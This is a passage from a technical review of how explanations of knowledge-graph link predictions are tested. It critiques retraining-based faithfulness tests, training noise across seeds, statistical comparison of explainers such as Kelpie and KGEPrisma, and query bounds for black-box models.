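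Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps a text more natural. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) swaps each token for others with similar embeddings. The language models it studies can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it compares many answers before and after a swap. An encoder that always returns the same vector for the same text would need only one query per swap. But swapping a word doesn't measure the same thing as deleting it, because replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" may barely change a text's vector even if the vector depends heavily on the idea of low cost.

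*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo et al., 2026) explains image classifiers that return only probabilities, and it avoids damaged inputs by generating new ones. A language model writes a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier's response guides the next description. The loop repeats until it finds descriptions that the classifier strongly associates with a class. The same loop could search for pictures that an encoder places close to a given caption. These pictures would show what the encoder generally associates with the caption, within the limits of what the generator can draw, but they wouldn't explain the similarity score of any particular photo.

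## Do predictions fail when the cited facts are removed?

Deletion tests for encoders need only a few more queries, but to test an explanation of a link prediction, researchers have to retrain the model without the cited facts and check whether it still makes the same prediction.

### The retraining test

Most versions of the test have five steps:

1. Train a model and choose some predictions that it ranks first.
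2. Run the explainer on each prediction and collect the facts it cites.
3. Remove the cited facts for all the predictions from the training data.
4. Train the model again from scratch with the same settings.
5. Rank the answers to the same questions again and measure how far they have fallen.

Every prediction starts at rank 1, so Hits@1 and MRR both start at 1, and lower values after retraining count in the explainer's favour.

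Testers remove all the cited facts together to save time, since this takes a single training run. Testing 100 explanations separately would take 25 hours at the 15 minutes per run that Lawrence and colleagues reported, and testers would have to repeat this for every explainer, model and dataset.

The last step can mislead if the tester deletes the cited facts from the filter list as well as from the training data. For example, Kelpie explained the prediction that Billy Halop acted in *Hell's Kitchen* by citing three other films in which he appeared. Those films are also correct answers to (Billy Halop, acted_in, ?), so the filtered setting leaves them out of the ranking. Deleting the three facts from the filter list puts the films back in. *Hell's Kitchen* could then drop from rank 1 to rank 4 without any change in its score, and the explanation would appear to have worked. This mistake favours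 explainers that cite facts with the same head and relation as the prediction. Wehner and colleagues, who credit this point to *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, therefore keep the original filter list throughout.

### Two tests of ComplEx on FB15k-237

Rossi and colleagues ran the test in 2022 on 100 randomly chosen correct predictions for each combination of model and dataset. Lonardi and colleagues repeated it in 2025 on 50 predictions by ComplEx on FB15k-237. The table gives the share of predictions that lost first place after retraining, which equals the fall in Hits@1.

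| Explainer | Facts cited per prediction | Rossi and colleagues | Lonardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.8 to 3.9 | 59% | 28% |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 44% | 22% |
| Gradient shift | 1 | 34% | 20% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | not tested | 14% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 9% | 4% |

The order is similar in both tests, but the effects in the second are about half as large. Even in Kelpie's better result, 41 of the 100 predictions survived the removal of nearly four facts each, so the explanations for those predictions were not necessary as Rossi and colleagues define the term. In the newer test, 36 of 50 survived.

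Small samples explain only part of the gap. With 50 predictions, the standard error of these percentages is about six points, and with 100 it is about five. Sampling error could explain the difference in CRIAGE's results and perhaps in gradient shift's, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference in Kelpie's.

The new training settings that Lonardi and colleagues chose are a more likely cause. With the old settings, the loss on held-out facts rose during training, which usually means that a model is fitting its training facts too closely. Such a model may be more sensitive to losing a few of them. The new model was also somewhat less accurate, with a Hits@1 of 0.227 on the test set against 0.271 for the old settings. If it got mainly the easier questions right, its correct predictions may have had more evidence behind them, so removing a few facts would be less likely to change them.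 Lonardi and colleagues don't discuss the gap, so both explanations are guesses. Training the model with each group of settings and explaining the same predictions would test them.

Whatever the cause, a retraining score depends on the training settings as well as the explainer. Kelpie's facts were necessary for most of ComplEx's predictions on FB15k-237 with one group of settings, but not with the other.

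### Why some graphs give better scores

Kelpie did much better on other graphs in the older test. With ComplEx, 98% of predictions on WN18RR and 96% on YAGO3-10 no longer ranked first. Rossi and colleagues think FB15k-237 is harder because biases in the data make some answers easy to predict whatever the graph records about the head. The currency of a person's net worth may be one such answer.

The number of facts per entity probably matters too. An average entity appears in about 37 training facts in FB15k-237 but only about four in WN18RR. Kelpie's explanations for ComplEx on WN18RR had 3.16 facts on average, so removing all the facts in an explanation often removes most of the training facts about a word. An entity with no training facts left keeps roughly its random starting vector, and every prediction about it is likely to fail. On a sparse graph, an explainer that picked three or four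 of the head's facts at random might therefore do well. Rossi and colleagues didn't include such a baseline in their main comparison.

Their tests of sufficient explanations add facts instead of removing them. For each of the 100 predictions, they gave the cited facts to ten other entities, retrained the model, and counted how many of the 1,000 entities got the same top answer as the original prediction. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, 38% did with Kelpie's explanations, 25% with gradient shift's and 4% with CRIAGE's. On WN18, 95% did with Kelpie's explanations, which contained only one fact each.

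This test alters the graph much more than removal does. On FB15k-237, it adds an average of 2.5 false facts for each of 1,000 entities, so the retrained model learns from about 2,500 false facts, and up to 7% of all entities receive some. Those facts may also change the vectors of the other entities they mention, so the test doesn't quite measure what would happen if only one entity received false facts.

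### KGEPrisma's perfect score

Wehner and colleagues tested KGEPrisma, which finds patterns around similar vectors, on 30 predictions per setting and repeated the test ten times. They chose predictions on which the model performed perfectly. The table gives the average MRR on FB15k-237 after the cited facts were removed. A lower MRR means the explainer did better.

| What they removed | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
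|---|---|---|---|
| A random path near the prediction | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| AnyBURL explanation | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gradient-shift explanation | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kelpie explanation | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| KGEPrisma explanation, linear surrogate | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| KGEPrisma explanation, decision trees | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| KGEPrisma explanation, nonlinear surrogate | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

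For TransE, no explainer did much better than removing a random path. Removing Kelpie's explanations made only about 10% of the predictions fail in Wehner and colleagues' test, whereas Rossi and colleagues had found that it made 54% of TransE's correct predictions fail on the same dataset. The main difference may be how the two teams chose their predictions. Rossi and colleagues drew correct ones at random. Wehner and colleagues took the best-performing ones, and for TransE most of these were self-loops, which don't depend on the surrounding facts, so explainers could rarely account for them by citing other facts.

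For DistMult, two versions of KGEPrisma brought the MRR down to 0.00, which is surprisingly low. If just one of the 30 predictions had stayed in first place in each run, the MRR would have been at least 0.03. Without a few of the facts that support an answer, a model would normally still rank it near the top, especially if the answer is a common one such as "US dollars".

One possible reason is that KGEPrisma removes more facts. The test deletes all the facts that fill in the patterns KGEPrisma finds, but Wehner and colleagues don't report how many that is. In their examples, the explanation of an actor's net worth in dollars had six facts, two for each of three films (one linking the film to the actor and one giving the currency of its budget). The explanation for the Treponemataceae on WN18RR had three. Kelpie can cite at most four facts, and the random path on FB15k-237 had two. A fairer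 baseline would remove the same number of facts as KGEPrisma, chosen at random from the same neighbourhood.

The predictions may also have been too similar. Kelpie's MRR of 0.37 for DistMult has a spread of 0.38 between runs. (The paper calls this a variance, but numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance that large, so it is probably a standard deviation.) If the 30 predictions in each run succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation of their average would be at most about 0.09. They must therefore have tended to fail together, perhaps because many shared a relation or an answer. In that case the test is closer to a handful of independent trials than to 30, and one well-chosen deletion could make all the predictions fail.

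KGEPrisma did not have this advantage on every graph. For DistMult on WN18RR, its best version reduced MRR to 0.26, slightly worse than AnyBURL at 0.22 and Kelpie at 0.23. For TransE on Kinship, a graph of family relations, Kelpie and gradient shift both reduced MRR to 0.05, while KGEPrisma left it above 0.50. Wehner and colleagues examined the explanations and found that TransE depended mostly on inverse relations there, which Kelpie and gradient shift reliably identified. KGEPrisma more often cited other plausible patterns that were less faithful to the model.

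### Longer explanations do more damage

The comparison by Sun and colleagues shows how much length matters. They ran their explainer, eXpath, with different limits on the number of facts it could cite, and measured the share of the original MRR that was lost after retraining. (Their test covers missing heads as well as missing tails, and averages five training runs.)

| Facts allowed | Average over 12 combinations of model and dataset | ComplEx on FB15k-237 |
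|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The same method looks far better when it cites eight facts than when it cites one. An explainer can therefore win a comparison by citing more facts, even if it doesn't choose them any better.

Much of Kelpie's lead seems to come from using more facts per explanation. Rossi and colleagues also tested a version of Kelpie limited to one fact and considered its results comparable to those of the best rival methods. Across their 15 combinations of model and dataset, though, gradient shift made more predictions fail than one-fact Kelpie in nine, fewer in five, and the same number in one. Most of these differences were small. The gap was clearer in Sun and colleagues' tests, where the average loss of MRR with one fact per explanation was 0.49 for both eXpath and the AnyBURL explainer, 0.45 for gradient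 shift and 0.38 for Kelpie. With up to four facts, the loss was 0.66 for eXpath and 0.59 for Kelpie.

Kelpie's search for combinations is still useful, because removing a single fact can't break a prediction that has redundant support. Sun and colleagues give the example of a prediction that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The AnyBURL explainer cited the fact that links the film to its prequel. Removing that fact had no effect, because the graph also records the third film as the second film's sequel, which is the same information in reverse. Removing the four facts that eXpath chose destroyed the prediction almost completely.

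The AnyBURL explanation scored zero in that case, but the model may well have used the prequel fact. The retraining test can't distinguish a fact the model ignored from one it used but could replace. A low score shows that a fact wasn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the explanation was wrong.

Longer explanations aren't always more effective, either. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, ComplEx predicted that Frances McDormand was nominated for a particular Emmy award. Kelpie cited four other nominees, and removing those facts lowered the prediction's reciprocal rank by 38%. Removing the one fact that listed the award under McDormand's name lowered it by 89%.

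Rossi and colleagues checked whether Kelpie's explanations contained facts they didn't need. They left out a random part of each explanation, removed only the rest from the training data, and retrained. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, this reduced the fall in Hits@1 by 39%, from 0.59 to about 0.36. Most of these explanations had four facts, so on average removing about half the facts caused about 60% of the full fall, and the other half contributed less. For ComplEx on WN18, leaving out part of each sufficient explanation necessarily eliminated the entire effect, because each explanation had only one fact and leaving it out left nothing to add.

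CRIAGE's poor results need a different explanation, because it cites as many facts as gradient shift. It considers only facts that share the prediction's tail, but this restriction is probably not the main problem. Sun and colleagues found that facts about the tail generally matter less, yet when they restricted eXpath to a single fact about the tail, removing that fact still lowered the MRR of ComplEx and ConvE by 49% on average, compared with 9% for CRIAGE.

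### Judging length and effect together

Keeping an explanation short can conflict with giving it a large effect, so Lonardi and colleagues propose to judge length and effect together. They count one explanation as better than another only if it is shorter or more effective, and no worse in the other respect. If neither is better, the user has to decide whether the extra effect is worth the extra reading.

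In their own test, they measured effect by the average number of places a prediction fell. Removing the facts Kelpie cited, 3.92 on average, lowered predictions by 0.58 places, while removing the single fact gradient shift cited lowered them by 0.30. Kelpie had the larger effect but gradient shift needed fewer facts, so neither is better on both measures. Gradient shift does beat the other three methods, which also cite one fact but had smaller effects: 0.28 places for one-fact Kelpie, 0.16 for AnyBURL and 0.14 for CRIAGE.

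Dividing the effect by the number of facts would penalise explanations that cite redundant evidence. If a prediction holds when either of two facts is removed but fails when both are, removing the first has no effect and removing the second has the whole effect, so an average of half the effect per fact describes neither removal.

How the methods compare also depends on how we measure their effect. One-fact Kelpie moved 11 of the 50 predictions out of first place, by a total of 14 places. Gradient shift moved ten, by a total of 15 places, so it does better by average fall, while one-fact Kelpie does better by Hits@1. AnyBURL and CRIAGE have almost the same average fall, although AnyBURL moved seven predictions by a total of eight places and CRIAGE moved two by a total of seven. The published averages imply that one of CRIAGE's two fell to second place and the other to seventh.

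MRR has the further problem that it is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. In full, Lonardi and colleagues' example of two predictions that start at rank 2 compares three imaginary explainers:

| Explainer | Ranks after removal | Total fall | MRR | Predictions still in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 6 places | (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.31 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 2 places | (1/3 + 1/3)/2 = 0.33 | 0 |
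| C | 2 and 4 | 2 places | (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.38 | 1 |

A is the best explainer by MRR alone, although it had no effect on one of the predictions. Of the summary numbers, only the last column shows that B affected both predictions. Hits@1 and Hits@10 would not reflect any change in the table, because both predictions start below first place and end in the top ten.

Lonardi and colleagues suggest using only predictions that start at the same rank, and reporting MRR together with Hits@k. The tests above mostly do this by using predictions that start at rank 1. Even then, a fall from first to second place lowers a prediction's reciprocal rank slightly more than a fall from second place to last. MRR therefore mostly reflects how many predictions lost first place. That suits the definition of a necessary explanation, but it obscures whether those predictions fell to second place or much further.

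### Removing many explanations at once

Removing the cited facts for all predictions at once can inflate an explainer's score. Suppose two predictions depend on the same fact, and an explainer cites that fact for the first prediction but an irrelevant fact for the second. If the tester removes both facts and retrains once, both predictions fail and the explainer scores two out of two. If the tester retrains separately for each prediction, removing only the fact cited for it, only the first prediction fails and the explainer scores one out of two.

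Sun and colleagues argue that such overlaps are rare if the sample is small and the predictions involve different entities. Their argument seems reasonable for 100 random predictions on FB15k-237, where Kelpie's explanations total about 380 of the 272,115 training facts. It is less convincing when testers select predictions in a way that makes them similar, as may have happened in the test of KGEPrisma.

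One extra training run would help check whether predictions also fail when facts cited for other predictions are removed. The tester could remove the facts cited for half the predictions from the training data, retrain the model, and count the failures in the other half. Some predictions would fail anyway, because retraining changes a few answers even when the data stays the same. Any failures beyond that number would come from removing the facts.

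Sun and colleagues also score combinations of explainers. They run two explainers, retrain the model once for each, and then keep whichever explanation did more damage to each prediction. Combining Kelpie and eXpath this way raised the average loss of MRR to 0.71, compared with 0.59 and 0.66 separately. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the two methods complement each other, but choosing the better result after the test raises the score even if the methods have no special strengths. For example, if two explainers each break a random half of the predictions, choosing the better result each time gives a success rate of 75%. A fair test would choose between the explanations before retraining, or retrain again to score the chosen ones.

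### Asking people instead

Rossi and colleagues also tested Kelpie on 44 people aged 23 to 79, most of whom did not work in computer science. The study used 36 correct predictions by ComplEx and TransE on YAGO3-10, each with an explanation. For each one, participants rated how clear the notion of a necessary or sufficient explanation was, chose what they expected to happen if someone removed or added the cited facts, and rated how reliable the model seemed.

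The average rating for clarity was 8.6 out of 10, and 85% of the answers about removing or adding facts were correct. The choices were the actual effect, no effect, "I don't know" and a nonsensical answer, so people could do well just by understanding the definition. The results show that readers can learn what Kelpie's explanations claim, but not that the claims are true.

Participants rated ComplEx's reliability at 7.1 and TransE's at 5.6. Rossi and colleagues suggest that ComplEx relies more on patterns that match human intuition. That inference assumes Kelpie explained both models equally faithfully, and their retraining tests on YAGO3-10 suggest it didn't. Removing the facts in Kelpie's necessary explanations made 96% of ComplEx's predictions and 74% of TransE's fail. Its sufficient explanations converted 86% of other entities for ComplEx but only 5% for TransE. Some participants may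 have distrusted TransE because they saw poor explanations of it. All 36 predictions were correct, so the study also couldn't show whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes.

Language models could replace the participants, which would make such studies cheap enough to run on thousands of explanations. A tester could prompt a language model to guess the missing entity with and without the explanation, and count how often the explanation helps. This would measure whether the cited facts are useful evidence to a reader with the language model's background knowledge. For well-known people and places, the language model may guess correctly without the explanation, so adding it couldn't improve the result. An explainer could also get an excellent score by choosing the most informative facts in the graph without consulting the embedding model.

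Evidence that is useful to a reader can be irrelevant to the model. ConvE predicted that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan, and the AnyBURL explainer cited the fact that it is an anime film. The corresponding rule is right 85% of the time in the graph, but when Sun and colleagues removed the fact and retrained the model, the prediction's MRR did not fall. Human readers and language models would probably both approve this explanation, even though it fails the retraining test.

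In drug discovery, the people judging an explanation are often scientists deciding which experiment to run. Lonardi and colleagues include two drug-research projects among their examples of a growing trend towards human evaluation. They also distinguish questions that can be answered by retraining the model from questions that need a laboratory. Retraining without (A, reacts_with, C) can show whether the model would then rank (A, produces, B) lower, but no change in the model's scores can establish whether an interaction between two drugs improves treatment for patients.

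Expert reviewers can judge whether an explanation fits known biology and suggests a worthwhile experiment. That is useful to a drug company, which may care more about finding a treatment than about how the model found it. But an explainer that always returned the best-documented path between a drug and a disease could satisfy the reviewers without reflecting the model. A successful experiment, like those in *Hakken*, would confirm only the prediction.

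## How much of the measured effect is training noise?

The retraining test counts every prediction that loses first place as a success for the explainer. But training starts from random vectors, shuffles the facts and draws random false triples, so some predictions will lose first place even when a model is retrained on the same facts. To measure how many, Wehner and colleagues retrained each model on the complete training data and checked the 30 predictions that the original model had ranked first. The table gives the share that stayed in first place, averaged over ten repetitions.

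| Graph | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| WN18RR | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Kinship | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

With no facts missing, ConvE lost 29% of its predictions on FB15k-237 and DistMult lost 45% on Kinship. The most stable model was a different one on each graph. (Wehner and colleagues report a spread of 0.00 for ConvE's 0.71, which can't be right if every repetition used 30 predictions, because no whole number out of 30 comes to 0.71.)

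Much of this loss comes from testing only on predictions that the first model got right. Suppose a model always gets 50 questions right, and gets each of another 100 right in half of its training runs. One run gets about 100 right. If a tester picks those 100 questions and retrains the model, the new model will get all 50 reliable ones right again, but only about 25 of the other 50. Hits@1 on the chosen questions falls from 1 to about 0.75, although the new model is just as accurate overall, because it also gets about 25 questions right that the first model missed.

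The effect of an explanation should therefore be measured from the baseline. When Wehner and colleagues removed Kelpie's explanations, DistMult's Hits@1 on FB15k-237 fell to 0.27. That is 0.51 below the baseline, which is still a large effect, though smaller than the 0.73 drop from a perfect score. For TransE, removing Kelpie's explanations lowered Hits@1 by 0.10, to 0.90, but 0.06 of that drop would have happened anyway. Removing a random path near the prediction left ConvE at 0.64, compared with a baseline of 0.71, but that difference could easily be chance because the random-path results had a spread of 0.43 between repetitions.

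Noise was probably lower in the two tests of ComplEx on FB15k-237, one by Rossi and colleagues and the other by Lonardi and colleagues. Removing the facts that CRIAGE selected broke only 9% of predictions in the first test and 4% in the second. Those failures include any that retraining alone would have caused, so the percentages are a rough upper limit on the noise. The amount of noise evidently depends on the training set-up, so testers can't use a figure from another paper.

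### How much do two runs differ?

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models, including TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and RotatE, with five seeds each. The usual summary metrics varied little between seeds. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237, for example, was 0.312 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

The answers themselves changed much more. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to at most about 60% of questions. Two RotatE runs on FB15k-237 shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers, and all five runs gave the same top ten for only 54 of 40,932 questions. TransE was much more stable. Two of its runs gave the same top answer at least 80% of the time and shared nearly eight of their top ten.

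The vectors also changed between training runs. Two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 shared an average of 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. KGEPrisma builds its explanations from nearest neighbours, so it may explain the same prediction differently after retraining. Both explanations could still be faithful, since the two models may rely on different evidence. The AnyBURL explainer mostly gives the same explanation for every seed without using the model, so such consistency doesn't count in an explainer's favour.

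Méroué and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness one at a time: the starting vectors, the order of the facts, the false triples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training. Each source alone caused about as much disagreement as all four together. Training on five different types of graphics processor with every seed fixed had an effect of the same size.

Fixing the random seed makes it hard to avoid training noise because deleting a fact changes which facts training processes together. Even an irrelevant deletion may therefore lead to a noticeably different model. Fixing the seed can also hide the noise, since a tester who retrains on the same hardware without removing anything may get exactly the same model and conclude that there is none. A useful baseline requires retraining with new seeds or after removing unrelated facts.

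However, most of the answers that Méroué and colleagues compared were wrong, while explainer tests usually use correct predictions, which seem to be more stable. In a later study, *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained models with 20 seeds each. An average ComplEx run ranked the correct answer first for 25% of the questions on FB15k-237, and at least one of the 20 runs did so for 36%. Those questions were therefore answered correctly in 0.25/0.36 = 69% of runs on average. Questions that more runs answer correctly make up a larger share of any one run's correct answers, so a correct answer from one run should reappear in another at least about two thirds of the time. The figures for DistMult are the same, which is consistent with the baseline of 0.78 in Wehner and colleagues' test.

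Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, looked at whether the correct answer was in the top ten. Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. They retrained each model with new seeds, kept up to ten versions whose Hits@10 was within 0.01 of the original's, and computed two measures:

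- Ambiguity is the share of test questions on which at least one of the new versions disagrees with the original.
- Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single new version disagrees with it.

Across six models on WN18RR and FB15k-237, ambiguity ranged from 8% to 39% and discrepancy from 3% to 15%. Discrepancy is closer to what happens in a retraining test with one new model. Conflicts were more common for relations with few facts, and slightly more common for entities with few facts.

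On FB15k-237, Zhu and colleagues found the most ambiguity in TransE and the least in RotatE, whereas Méroué and colleagues found that TransE was the most stable model and RotatE one of the least. Both results can be right, since RotatE might reliably keep the correct answer in its top ten while the other nine change. The teams also used different code and training settings, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, a model that is stable by one measure may not be stable by another, so the baseline should use the same measure as the test.

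Voting reduces the disagreement. Range voting, which worked best for Zhu and colleagues, rescales each of ten models' scores to between −1 and 1 and ranks candidates by the sums. This lowered TransE's ambiguity on FB15k-237 from 0.39 to 0.10. Méroué and colleagues found that votes among five models also made the top ten more stable, but substantial disagreement remained. Voting can't stabilise nearest neighbours, because it combines rankings and produces no new vectors. If a company uses a vote of ten models, testing an explanation of its predictions means retraining all ten.

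### What "depends on this fact" can mean

When training uses no penalty and no false triples, France always ranks first for Ana if the Lyon fact is included. Without that fact, France ranks first only if Ana's first coordinate starts above 2/3, which happens in one run out of six if starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

The claim that the prediction depends on the Lyon fact could then mean two different things. As a claim about the recipe, it is an average over training runs:

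effect of X = P(t ranks first after training on G) − P(t ranks first after training on G ∖ X)

For the Lyon fact, this is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. A necessary explanation could then be a smallest set of facts whose removal brings the second probability below a threshold such as one half.

The claim could also be about the particular model the outsider has. If Ana's first coordinate started at 0.8 in that run, France would have ranked first even without the Lyon fact, and if it started at 0.1, Spain would have. The finished vectors are the same in both cases, so they can't show which case occurred. Ordinary retraining can't show it either, because each run draws a new starting value.

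*MAGIC* (2025) draws the same distinction for machine learning in general. Most methods that attribute predictions to training data estimate how a new model would behave on average, and some of their error comes from randomness that no method could attribute to the data. The paper proposes fixing all randomness so that only the data can change the result. A developer who kept the seeds and hardware could replay a run this way, but an outsider could not.

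An average can also hide a fact's influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how the training data affects the whole distribution of a model's outputs over training runs. Suppose France's score is 0.5 above Spain's in every run when some fact is in the training data. Without that fact, France leads by 2 in half the runs and trails by 1 in the others. The average lead is still 0.5, so an explainer that looks only at average scores would miss that France now ranks first only half the time.

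In image classifiers, training noise can hide the effect of removing a single training image. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, removed single images from small training sets and retrained from ten random starting points. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the removal made no difference. The average was 0.33 for handwritten digits and 0.69 for small photos, whereas researchers usually look for values below 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting such attributions only for the rare pairs in which the effect clearly exceeds the noise.

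The test may overstate the noise, though. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, but this one gave 0.69. A likely reason is that it measured noise by comparing every model trained without an image with every model trained with it. Each model had a counterpart that began from the same starting point, and comparing only these pairs would have cancelled some of the noise.

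### Is 72% different from 86%?

Comparisons of explainers have similar problems. In Lonardi and colleagues' test, 72% of 50 predictions stayed in first place after the removal of Kelpie's facts, compared with 86% for the AnyBURL explainer's. If we treat these as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28/50 + 0.86 × 0.14/50) = 0.08

The difference of 0.14 is about 1.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.30, so Kelpie's facts could be far more effective than AnyBURL's or no more effective.

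The samples weren't independent, however, because both explainers faced the same 50 predictions. Some predictions break easily whatever the explainer cites, and others hardly ever break. A paired test removes this variation by looking only at the predictions on which the explainers had different results. Kelpie broke 14 predictions and AnyBURL broke seven, but the outcome depends on how many they both broke:

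| Predictions broken by both | Broken only by Kelpie | Broken only by AnyBURL | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 14 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Each p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. The same two percentages could therefore be fairly good or weak evidence for Kelpie, and papers should report the result for each prediction so that readers can tell which.

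Even the paired test leaves out most of the training noise. When a tester removes all of an explainer's facts at once, all 50 predictions come from a single retrained model. If that run learns one relation badly, several predictions can fail together. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) makes the same point about tests on images and text, where test items that share a training run also share some of its noise. Adding runs, rather than predictions, solves this.

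For this reason, Wehner and colleagues' ten repetitions are a clear improvement. For DistMult on FB15k-237, Hits@1 fell to 0.25 with the AnyBURL explainer, 0.26 with gradient shift and 0.27 with Kelpie, with spreads of 0.26 to 0.33. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of each average is about 0.1. All three explainers clearly did better than the baseline of 0.78, but the differences between them are too small to rank them.

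### A better test

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating what an attribution method is meant to estimate from the approximation it uses. The following test estimates the average effect over training runs:

1. Choose predictions at random from those that the original model ranks first, and run every explainer on that model. Don't use the original model again, because the choice of predictions favours it.
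2. Train ten new models on the complete data, each with a different seed.
3. For each explainer, remove the facts it cites and train ten models with the same ten seeds. Do the same for a control that removes equally many random facts from the same neighbourhoods. If the explainers cite different numbers of facts, use one control for each number.
4. For each prediction, calculate the share of runs in which the answer ranks first, with and without the facts. The difference is the estimated effect of removing them.
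5. Compare explainers prediction by prediction. To find the uncertainty, repeatedly redraw both the predictions and the seeds at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time.

Using the same seeds for every explainer takes no extra work and cancels any noise that the runs share. This may not cancel much noise in these models, since Méroué and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts made runs differ. Most of the benefit of pairing probably comes from using the same predictions.

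The test takes 70 training runs with five explainers and one control, or about 18 hours at 15 minutes per run. That is practical, but the test removes the facts for all predictions together. Removing them separately for 50 predictions would take 2,500 runs for the five explainers alone, or 26 days.

Ten seeds are enough to compare explainers across many predictions, but often too few to judge a single explanation. If an answer ranks first in eight of ten runs with the facts and three of ten without them, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.07. With the same proportions over 20 runs per condition, the p-value falls to about 0.004. Testing whether one prediction depends on one fact may therefore take dozens of training runs.

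Noise also affects tests that compare estimated influence with actual influence. Vary and colleagues study a common version that retrains a model on many random subsets of the data and correlates its outputs with the ones an attribution method predicted. Noise lowers the correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance caused by the seeds divided by the variance caused by the data. For an image classifier, λ was about 3.4, so even a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models, λ was 0.2 and 0.4, so the problem was much smaller. Training on each subset with two seeds is enough to estimate λ and correct for it, because two models trained on the same data differ only by noise. The correction should also work for knowledge graphs, though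 λ may be very different there.

Testing only predictions that every retraining reproduces avoids the noise, but it can change which predictions the test covers. In *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué and colleagues left out the weakest models and compared easy questions, which every remaining run answered correctly, with hard ones, which none did. On FB15k-237, the correct answer to a typical easy question already appeared in 966 training facts with the same relation, compared with five for a hard one. Many of the stable predictions may therefore be common answers, such as US dollars for a person's net worth, that don't depend on any particular fact. On WN18RR, the graph already contained the reversed fact for 98% of the easy questions, so keeping only stable predictions there would favour these easily explained cases.

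## What can be guaranteed about faithfulness without the internals?

Outsiders can check claims about a model's scores by querying the model, either exactly or within a known margin of error. Claims about the training data are much harder to establish from a finished model, and for some of them no method can do better than guessing. Retraining a model without a given fact can only estimate how likely a prediction is to fail without that fact.

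### What queries can settle exactly

If an interface always gives the same answer to the same query and doesn't round it, every score it returns is an exact fact about the model and needs no confidence interval. For example, France scores 4 for Ana and Spain scores 3.5, and removing "cheap" from the hotel description lowers its similarity to the search by 0.02.

A knowledge graph has a finite number of entities, so an outsider can sometimes check every case. For example, suppose the claim is that a model ranks Japan first as the nationality of everyone born in Tokyo. If the graph contains 300 such people and 200 countries, an outsider can prove the claim or find a counterexample with 60,000 queries. Nobody can check every case for a text encoder, because it accepts an unlimited number of texts.

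Someone who knows the formula can also prove statements about inputs no one has queried. In Ana's model, France ranks above Spain for every person whose vector (a, b) satisfies b < 3a, including people who aren't in the graph. Queries alone can't establish this for an unknown function, because it could take any value between the points queried.

Exact results for one text may not carry over to a slightly different one. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rated each word of a text by how much a classifier's confidence fell without it, which takes n + 1 queries for n words. They then edited the text (with typos, deleted or reordered words, synonyms, or a translation into German and back) and rated the words again. The top word changed in 47% of cases for two small classifiers built on text encoders, and in 12.5% for four larger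 language models. The model may depend on different words after the edit, so a new top word isn't an error. The 12.5% figure may be partly an artefact, because Zhang and colleagues broke ties for first place by choosing the leftmost word. A model whose confidence stayed the same whichever word was missing would therefore nearly always appear stable.

### How many queries does an average need?

Many explainers hide random parts of an input and report an average over the results. A sample average differs from the true average over all possible perturbations, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the outsider draws N perturbations independently, then

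P( |sample average − true average| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to δ, the acceptable risk of a larger error, and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 samples are enough. The usual normal approximation gives only 385, but Hoeffding's inequality is proven to hold for any model, which suits an outsider who knows nothing about the model. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 1,060, but reducing the error to 0.01 at 95% confidence increases it to 18,445.

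The same calculation applies to rules about knowledge graphs. An outsider needs 738 randomly chosen people to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often a model ranks the country of a person's birthplace first. This number is the same whether the graph contains ten thousand people or ten million.

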